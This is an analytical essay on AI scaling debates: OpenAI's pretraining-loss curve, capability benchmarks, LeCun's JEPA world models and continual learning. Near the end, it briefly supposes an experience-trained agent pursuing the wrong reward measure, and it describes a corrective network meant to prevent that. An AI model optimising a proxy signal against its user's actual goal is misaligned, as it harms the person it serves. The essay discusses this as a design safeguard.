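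The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The assumption could fail in either direction. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that after a mistake, every later token builds on faulty text, which makes further mistakes likely. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only a few tokens decide whether an answer is right. If 50 tokens out of 1,000 each carry a 1% risk of error and the others almost none, the answer is correct about 60% of the time.

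Recovery from mistakes matters more. Suppose that a model makes a mistake at 1% of its steps, and that checking finds and repairs 99% of those mistakes. Only 0.01% of steps then leave an unrepaired mistake, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds 90% of the time instead of 0.004%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says that LeCun's algebra is sound and that the open question is whether errors in systems with a checker are independent and beyond repair. Reasoning models already correct themselves in mid-answer to some extent. A model that wrote 30,000 tokens per problem and solved 80% of the problems would have to average no more than about one fatal error per 130,000 tokens.

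Even without any correction, the formula can support the case for scaling. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it to calculate the length of task that a model can finish half the time. That length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9%, and 6,931 at 99.99%. A test of single steps would show the last improvement as less than one percentage point. The paper also found that real models' accuracy does not stay constant over a long task, so these lengths are only a guide.

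Mistakes are less certain to be corrected in work that no program can check. A second model could look for them, but any that both models tend to miss would remain and compound as LeCun's formula predicts.

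## OpenAI's training losses and the capability record, 2022 to 2026

Companies rarely publish the losses of their largest models, so people arguing in 2024 about a slowdown had to rely on test scores and employees' impressions. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss barely changed between GPT-4, in early 2023, and GPT-5.2, in late 2025, and then fell quickly. Scores on tests of ability rose throughout.

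### What OpenAI measured

Each model predicted the same text, a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Because these were base models, reinforcement learning and long reasoning did not affect the results. OpenAI calls the measure log-perplexity, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it uses natural logarithms.

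The typical probability a model gives the true next token is therefore e^(−loss). This is 0.37 for GPT-3.5 (loss about 0.99), 0.40 for GPT-4 (loss 0.91), and 0.47 for a more recent model (loss about 0.76). Over 100 tokens, the more recent model gives the true text about three million times as much probability as GPT-4 does. These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, because code is more predictable than prose and OpenAI splits text into tokens differently.

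Pachocki associates each level of loss with an ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought. Below 0.8, he says, models developed "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.70, where a model would give the true token a probability of about one half. He doesn't know what they will be, and he says nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss.

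The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused the improvement in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. The earlier levels on Pachocki's list are also approximate. PaLM was already solving far more school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps in 2022, before GPT-4 existed. The list therefore records what OpenAI's models could do at each loss, but it gives no rule for predicting what the next model will do.

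### A flat stretch, then a steep fall

METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do, analysed the data two days after Raschka's post. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

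The slow rate is an average of two very different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only 0.008 from GPT-4 to o3, two years later. For OpenAI's main models, this was close to a plateau in the strictest sense, in which the loss stops falling. The near-plateau also makes the factor of seven less surprising. Epoch AI's records date GPT-3.5 to March 2022, a year before GPT-4, so the early fall was about 0.08 a year, half the pace of 2026. If GPT-3.5 is dated instead to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the early fall was faster than the recent one.

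GPT-4.5 reached a loss of 0.876, down from GPT-4's 0.91, which shows that more compute could still lower the loss during the flat years. By the corrected Chinchilla scaling law, the tenfold increase in compute that Karpathy described should remove about a third of the reducible loss. A later model reached 0.76, so at least 0.15 of GPT-4's loss was reducible, and GPT-4.5 should have lowered it by at least 0.05. The actual drop was about 0.034. This supports the employees who found Orion disappointing, but only weakly, because tenfold is an outsider's estimate and DeepMind fitted its formula to general text instead of code.

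### Larger runs, better methods or help from AI

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The timing is consistent with this explanation, because after GPT-4.5 OpenAI had put off larger pretraining runs in favour of reasoning training. When a company resumes scaling after a two-year pause, the loss should drop sharply even if returns to compute have not changed.

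Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would be far more informative than a plot against dates, but Pachocki published no such plot. If the points lay on the old curve, larger runs would explain the fall, but if they lay below it, OpenAI must have found better methods or data.

Anthropic's figures suggest that recent progress has not depended only on very large training runs. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used much less. Most of these models were therefore trained with less than five times GPT-4's compute, yet they are far better than GPT-4. Better data, better pretraining methods and reinforcement learning must account for much of the improvement.

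AI systems may also have helped design the new models. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR then let six AI models try to improve on an already fast version, with up to $10,000 each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

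Those two older models date from August 2025, about when OpenAI would have been planning the base models it released in early 2026. If the older models could not speed up a small training run, help from AI with research is unlikely to explain why the loss began to fall in February. It could explain more of the decline later in the year. But the contest is a hard test because people had already found the easy improvements, and it doesn't measure other help, such as writing code or running experiments.

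METR found a larger effect inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that help from AI with research probably accounted for most of the speedup. Outsiders can't properly check these figures. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

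In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) disputes the shape of METR's curve. dprkay replotted the Anthropic scores and found that they also fit a single jump, when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump from a larger model is ordinary scaling. Mowshowitz replies that a jump alone cannot explain the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, and dprkay agrees that some acceleration remains. They disagree about how much, and the redactions make that hard to settle.

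### Could the curve be an artefact?

Toby Ord, who argued that reinforcement learning scales poorly, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company measured the loss. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, thinks this is unlikely but possible.

One possible cause is the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary at GPT-4o. Larger vocabularies contain longer tokens, so the same file has fewer of them and each is harder to predict. If a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.91, its total loss is 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the file into 950 tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 910, but its average rises to 0.96. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's figures don't correct for the switch. If they don't, the models improved more during the flat stretch than the figures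 show. But the switch came in 2024, so it can't have caused the steep fall of 2026.

OpenAI also admits that it has little held-out data. A small sample may not represent code in general, let alone other text. It is less likely to produce a false trend, because OpenAI tests every model on the same files, and an unusually easy file is easy for all of them.

The most serious possibility is that newer training data resembles the test data more closely. A developer who adds code to the training mixture will lower the loss on code, whether or not the model improves at anything else. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares its models on benchmarks rather than by loss.

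Microsoft's test of the MAI-2 base model on the same held-out code, done with OpenAI's permission, partly answers this objection. The model uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so its loss of 0.819 is directly comparable, and it is about the same as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft's training data is less likely to contain text close to OpenAI's private code, so such text probably isn't the main reason that losses fell so far below GPT-4's. Both companies could still have lowered their losses by training on more code of every kind. Tests on several kinds of text would show how general the improvement is, with loss measured per byte so that differences in tokenizer don't matter.

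### Ability rose while the loss stood still

Two measures of ability cover the whole period. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It models each score as

score = σ(s × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ again rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Software finds the values that best fit all the known scores together, so Epoch AI can compare models that never took the same tests. Two models fix the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. With invented values of D = 140 and s = 0.1, models rated 130, 140, 150 and 160 would score 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. As with IQ, the units are a convention, so ten points at the top of the scale need not represent the same gain in ability as ten points at the bottom.

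METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person 4 hours and 20% of tasks that take a person 64 hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works.

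The table shows both measures alongside the loss. The losses of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 come from IT之家's report, the index scores from Epoch AI, and the horizons from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | ECI | METR horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 118.6 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 125.8 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 128.3 | |
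| o1 | 0.904 | 142.3 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137.2 | |
| o3 | 0.902 | 146.8 | |
| GPT-5.2 | little changed from GPT-4 | 152.0 | about 6 hours |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 14 points higher. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the obvious explanation, since neither changes the base model's loss. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o1 or o3 but scores lower than both. Three Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and early 2025 also had almost identical losses, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

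Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, used these comparisons in a reply to Pachocki. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on a loss they won't go below until they can monitor their models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't account for the second stage of training, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

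The flat loss from 2023 to 2025 therefore did not mean that abilities had plateaued. Epoch AI finds that the best index score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and that METR's horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised data, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, compared with seven in the original estimate. At the newer rate, a horizon grows about tenfold in a year, rather than a little over threefold.

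The two measures may have sped up because of reinforcement learning on particular kinds of tasks, rather than a broader gain in general ability. Both rely heavily on tasks that software can check, which are the tasks developers use for this training. Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One explanation Epoch AI offers is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

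### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate a horizon precisely, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection.

Suppose the collection contains only five 32-hour tasks and a model completes three of them. By the formula above, with k = 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would get this result about one time in six, and a model with a horizon of 64 hours about one time in three. Five tasks can't distinguish the two, although one horizon is four times the other. In May 2026 METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and said that measurements of longer horizons were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Adding longer tasks is expensive because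 METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes METR's measurement problem as getting worse in November.

### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems avoid one weakness of benchmarks, because the training data can't contain their solutions. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 then began producing "groundbreaking results", answering one question after another that mathematicians at the company had long thought about.

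The most striking claim, made in November 2026, is that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, written around 21 November, Mowshowitz mentioned a "claimed" proof made with Claude. A few days later he reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the hypothesis, and that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

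The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks that every step follows from the previous ones, so nobody has to read all 17.4 million lines to trust the check. People do have to run the check themselves and confirm that the final theorem states the Riemann hypothesis and that nothing unproved was assumed in the file. Mowshowitz's word doesn't establish that anyone outside Anthropic has done this, so the proof should count as a reported result for now. The joint credit also doesn't show whether Alpöge supplied the central idea, guided the search or mainly checked the outcome.

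If the proof holds, it would refute the view that language models can only recombine solutions people have already found, unless "recombine" is defined broadly enough to cover most of mathematics. It would be weaker evidence of how widely the methods behind it apply, because Lean checks every step of a proof exactly, so a system can make millions of attempts and discard the failures, as in the training of R1-Zero. Mowshowitz also reports a proof from Anthropic that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem. No program can check whether a paragraph is good, and Mowshowitz writes in the same newsletter that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing.

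### On trend, and short of the benchmarks

Sceptics can accept the rise in ability and still deny that it sped up in 2026. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September. That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's trend of about 14 since September 2024. The loss began to fall seven times as fast in February, but the index shows no comparable acceleration. Pretraining may have become the main source of gains while the returns to reinforcement learning shrank, roughly as Ord's figures would lead us to expect. Or the fall in loss on code may overstate how much the models improved at other things.

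Benchmark gains may also exceed gains in real work. Lee points out that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, whereas a job often involves other people, connected tasks and goals that change. Workers may not agree whether a task was done well.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs their own employees' tasks. He estimates the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. It was about 9 minutes at Google and, after he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's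 trend would predict.

Part of this gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times skilled programmers who are new to the project, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR would rate at two and a half hours might take an OpenAI engineer 15 minutes. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark lengths are still three to four times too long. The mix of tasks may account for some of the rest, since employees who find a model reliable at easy work may start giving it harder work, which keeps its success rate down as it improves.

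Naam's evidence is stronger on the current level of ability than on its growth, because the data cover only a few months at one company. The evidence also concerns research and engineering at AI companies, where workers know the tools well and software can check much of the output. If AI is 80% reliable there only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, human-level AI is further off than a 16-hour horizon suggests.

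## JEPA: the case for predicting the world instead of text

OpenAI's loss curve shows how well a model predicts code. Yann LeCun thinks that reducing this kind of loss, however far, will not lead to human-level AI, because text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. If he is right, language models face a missing-ability plateau that larger training runs on text will not end. He proposed an alternative in a 2022 position paper. Its abstract, which Benzon posted on the forum LessWrong in *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, opens with the question of how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals.

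His argument has three premises.

1. A mind needs a great deal of knowledge about the physical world, such as how objects fall and what happens when they collide, and text carries too little of it.
2. Video carries this knowledge, but a model that tries to predict every detail of a video wastes capacity on things nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree.
3. Planning requires a model that predicts the results of actions. LeCun defines a world model this way, as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", in a remark quoted in AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026).

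LeCun concludes that human-level AI needs a world model that learns from the senses, predicts abstract states and takes proposed actions into account. But he accepts that language models are becoming really good at writing code, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

LeCun points out that a four-year-old can clear a table, while a language model can't wash the dishes. But human-level AI only has to do intellectual work, so his conclusion follows only if that work also depends on physical understanding, or on the same ability to plan. Supporters of world models suspect that it does. Transformer reports that they think language models are unreliable on long office tasks because those models lack a good enough model of cause and effect.

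### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun supports the premise about text with a calculation he has changed over the years. Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’* gives the 2023 version, and IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* gives the newer one.

| | 2023 version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Child's age | 2 | 4 |
| Time awake | 32 million seconds | 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds |
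| Data through the optic nerves | 20 MB a second | 2 MB a second |
| Total visual data | 6 × 10^14 bytes | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes |
| Text corpus | 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes | 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes |
| Total text | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 0.9 × 10^14 bytes |
| Vision divided by text | 30 | about 1.3 |

In another version, which the data scientist Le (2025) summarises in *Model Distillation*, a four-year-old had seen 50 times as much data as the largest language models. That difference has since almost disappeared, because LeCun now assumes that each nerve fibre carries about one byte a second instead of ten, and because text corpora have grown. Some estimates of the optic nerves' capacity are lower still, at 1 to 10 megabits a second, which would give the child between 7 and 72 terabytes, less than the text corpus.

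Even the newer version supports only the modest claim that four years of seeing provide about as much raw data as nearly all the public text on the internet. But bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can gain from data. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so most of a child's visual data is repetition. LeCun replies that a system learning without labels needs this redundancy, because it can predict one part of a scene only if another part contains clues to it. That is a reasonable point about how to learn from video, but it also means that the number of bytes doesn't show how much a system can learn from video. People blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn to reason and plan. They do touch and move things, so their case is stronger evidence against the calculation than against the need for physical experience.

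The numbers show how inefficiently language models learn, since a person reading eight hours a day would need about half a million years to read 30 trillion tokens. They don't show whether predicting details wastes capacity or whether planning needs a world model. 林's *楊立昆再潑LLM冷水* describes a debate in which Adam Brown of Google DeepMind responded to the point about inefficiency by citing AlphaGo, the Go program, which needed far more practice than any person and still surpassed all human players.

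### How a JEPA learns

LeCun proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) to deal with details that a model can't predict. Suppose a ball reaches a fork in a track and rolls left in half the training videos and right in the others. A model trained to predict a single image with the smallest squared error across all pixels does best by predicting a faint ball on both tracks. LeCun made this point about blurry averages in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). A JEPA instead predicts a representation of the image, which is a list of numbers that a network has learned to compute from it. This representation can record that a ball is rolling and leave out the texture of the table.

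Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues trained the best-known JEPA at Meta and described it in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). Each training step works as follows.

1. The software cuts a video clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
3. A second encoder, the target encoder, turns the complete clip into vectors.
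4. A predictor receives the first encoder's vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the target encoder's vectors for those blocks.
5. The loss is the difference between the predicted vectors and the target vectors, and training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

In symbols, the loss is

L = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the complete clip, E and Ē are the two encoders, P is the predictor and Δ marks the hidden positions. The double bars mean that the software adds up the absolute differences. If the target is (0.8, −0.2) and the prediction is (0.5, 0.1), the loss is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

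If both encoders output (0, 0) for every clip, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the vectors contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. *MA-JEPA* (2026) describes two kinds of remedy. One is to treat the two encoders differently, as V-JEPA 2 does. The target encoder's parameters are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's and are never adjusted directly to reduce the loss, so the two encoders can't both switch to the same constant output in one step. This works well in practice but doesn't make collapse impossible. The other remedy adds a penalty unless the vectors for different inputs spread out. SIGReg, for example, pushes the vectors towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction, and a set of identical vectors is very far from that.

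Next-token prediction has no such problem, because the correct answer is a real token that the model can't change. This fixed target also lets companies compare language models by their loss, as OpenAI and Microsoft did, whereas a low JEPA loss may only mean that the target has become easy to predict. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun thinks this is why predicting raw data works for text but not for the physical world.

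JEPA is a way of arranging and training networks of any kind. V-JEPA 2's encoders and predictor are all transformers, so LeCun's programme changes what the model predicts and the data it learns from, but keeps the architecture behind today's language models.

### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arm

Assran's team trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. Such video teaches a model what tends to happen next but not what a robot's own movements will do. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of its movements. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes the current image and a proposed action and predicts the representation of the next image.

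To plan, the software encodes a photograph of the goal. It samples 800 possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate where each would lead, and keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It then samples new actions near the ones it kept. After ten rounds, the arm carries out the best action, and the software takes a new picture and plans again.

The team tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations, and in one laboratory also with Cosmos, an Nvidia video generator that the team had adapted to predict the results of actions.

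| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos (one laboratory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did best overall, but each laboratory ran only ten trials per task. The model scored higher at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, although the longer task includes a grasp. This may be due to chance or to the extra help the model got on the longer task, where people supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. Assran and colleagues also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

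The comparison with Cosmos bears most directly on the claim about wasted capacity. Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action from 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800, so V-JEPA 2-AC was about 150 times faster per candidate. Cosmos was slower partly because it has 7 billion parameters and was not built for robot control.

Long plans remain hard for both kinds of model. LeCun criticises language models because their errors compound, but V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions also become less accurate when it feeds them back in to predict further ahead.

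### What JEPA systems had shown by late 2026

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it would start with fundamental research, not a product, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. That September, its co-founder Michael Rabbat said it was still at the research stage and had no plans to announce products or a timetable, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. AMI Labs has therefore given outsiders little to judge its approach by.

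Further evidence comes from published research, mostly on robots and simulated control. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the representation, the predictor and the choice of actions together instead of in stages. Compared with earlier JEPAs, this raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, which still failed more than half the time. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes predictors with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on about 2.87 million recorded robot movements, compared with 23,000 for V-JEPA 2-AC. The paper also fits scaling laws to the results, so researchers who want an alternative to language models are now scaling JEPAs in much the same way.

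*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also gives some support for ignoring unpredictable detail. In its experiments, predicting representations held up better than predicting the input itself when observations were unpredictable or planning was difficult. According to its theory, a representation with few numbers may leave out something the planner needs, while one with many takes more data to learn. No one training an encoder can know in advance which details a future task will need.

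None of these systems rivals language models outside perception and control. JEPA researchers who work with language usually combine the two approaches. Assran's team connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos. *ER-JEPA* (2026) explains that LLM-JEPA adds a JEPA loss to ordinary next-token prediction. VL-JEPA predicts the representation of a text but uses a separate decoder to write. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that VL-JEPA, with 1.6 billion parameters, matches the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images while needing about a third as many decoding operations. This efficiency gain among small models is little evidence of how well JEPA would handle mathematics, programming or law.

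### World models inside language models

Defenders of language models reply that predicting text can produce a world model without anyone designing one. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in millions of games. Its training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet almost all the moves it predicted were legal.

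Li's team then trained small networks, called probes, to read the board from the model's internal vectors. The probes got under 2% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% with an untrained model. A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the team also altered the vectors to change the colour of a disc. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the model had built a representation of the board and used it to choose moves.

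In a less encouraging 2025 study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it a little more to output the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that had learned the law should have predicted the force easily, but this one did poorly. The formulas the researchers fitted to its outputs looked nothing like Newton's and differed for each sample of solar systems.

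The two results are compatible. To predict legal Othello moves, a model has to represent most of the board, but it can predict an orbit by continuing the curve without representing the force that causes it. Vafa's team also tested models on Othello and found that they tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. A model therefore learns whatever helps it predict its training data, which may be much less than the underlying law. Both experiments used small models and narrow data, so neither shows how much physics a large language model has learned.

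JEPAs predict representations instead of tokens, but they still depend on what their training data happen to contain. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a proof by LeCun and two colleagues that one kind of JEPA recovers the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed, under certain conditions, including that the training data cover the possible situations evenly. When data from a simulated robot arm met this condition, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the data came from an arm pursuing goals, which visited only some positions, R² never exceeded 0.5.

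### Adding video without leaving scaling

Developers can also accept that text is too narrow and add other kinds of data. World Labs, a company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, did this with *Atlas* (2026), a single transformer trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D scenes. It generates up to a minute of video and keeps the scene consistent as the camera moves. World Labs says that Atlas improves with more training compute and expects this to continue, but the company is describing its own product.

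Atlas produces its output by diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into one possible image. Such a model can show the ball going left at the fork in one video and right in another, so it avoids the blurry average. It still uses computation on every leaf, so LeCun's complaint about wasted computation still applies. His complaint about blur applies only to models that have to give a single best guess.

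PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, combines the two approaches. It takes a scene and a written description of an action, predicts how an internal representation will change, and turns the result back into video. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), the video lets people check the prediction against what happens, which is harder with a JEPA's vectors.

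These systems weaken the argument that scaling will not be enough because text is not enough, since developers can scale up training on video too. The need to predict the results of actions doesn't rule out language models either. GPT-6 Astra could hardly have finished the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in so few moves without some idea of what each move would do, although those games are far simpler than a kitchen. LeCun's best remaining argument is that a model which ignores irrelevant detail will learn and plan with much less computation. The robot trials favour him on planning speed, but researchers would need to compare JEPA with a video generator trained on the same data with the same compute to separate the effect of JEPA from that of model size.

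## Learning after training: the objection from fixed weights

V-JEPA 2 stops learning when its developers finish training it, and so does nearly every language model in use. Suppose a company hires a video editor and gives an AI model the same job. After six months, the editor knows what the audience enjoys, which clips her boss always rejects and which mistakes she tends to make. The model's parameters, or weights, haven't changed, so it starts each session where training left it. It lacks continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after the main training has ended. Reducing the model's loss would not give it this ability, because its weights would still be fixed after training.

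In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help him write essays. He rates them 5 out of 10. Within a session, a model made good suggestions after he had rewritten several paragraphs of a draft, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. He compares giving models written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and handing the next one a longer set of notes. Patel gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

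His argument is about whether models keep what they learn. Sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves with each example, is a separate complaint. A model could update its weights every night and still need 10,000 corrections to learn a preference that the editor picks up from three. Another model could learn it from three corrections but forget it by the next morning, which is closer to what Patel saw.

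### Karpathy's missing sleep, and the "era of experience"

In an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy compares the context window to working memory and calls the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training text. Patel illustrates the difference with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Its weights hold about 0.07 bits per training token, while its KV cache takes up 320 kilobytes for each token in the context, about 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage rather than understanding, but they help explain why a model answers questions about a book better when the chapter is in its context.

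Karpathy thinks people build up something like a context window during the day and distil part of it into the brain's connections during sleep. Language models have no such stage. He suggests adding one in which a model reviews what happened, writes practice material from it and trains a small set of weights for each user. He thinks this is difficult but achievable, and expects that fixing this gap and the other weaknesses of AI agents will take about a decade.

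Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, are more worried about what a model learns from. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. They argue that a model trained on human text and human ratings can't discover strategies that people don't yet recognise as good. They propose an agent that learns continuously from experience over months or years, with rewards based on the results of its actions. A health assistant, for example, would learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice. To keep the agent from pursuing the wrong measure, a second network would choose and combine such signals to suit the user's goal, and feedback on the user's satisfaction would be used to correct that network.

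Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. But AlphaProof is weak evidence about health or teaching, because a proof checker gives immediate feedback that is always correct, whereas a heart rate takes months to change and can change for many reasons.

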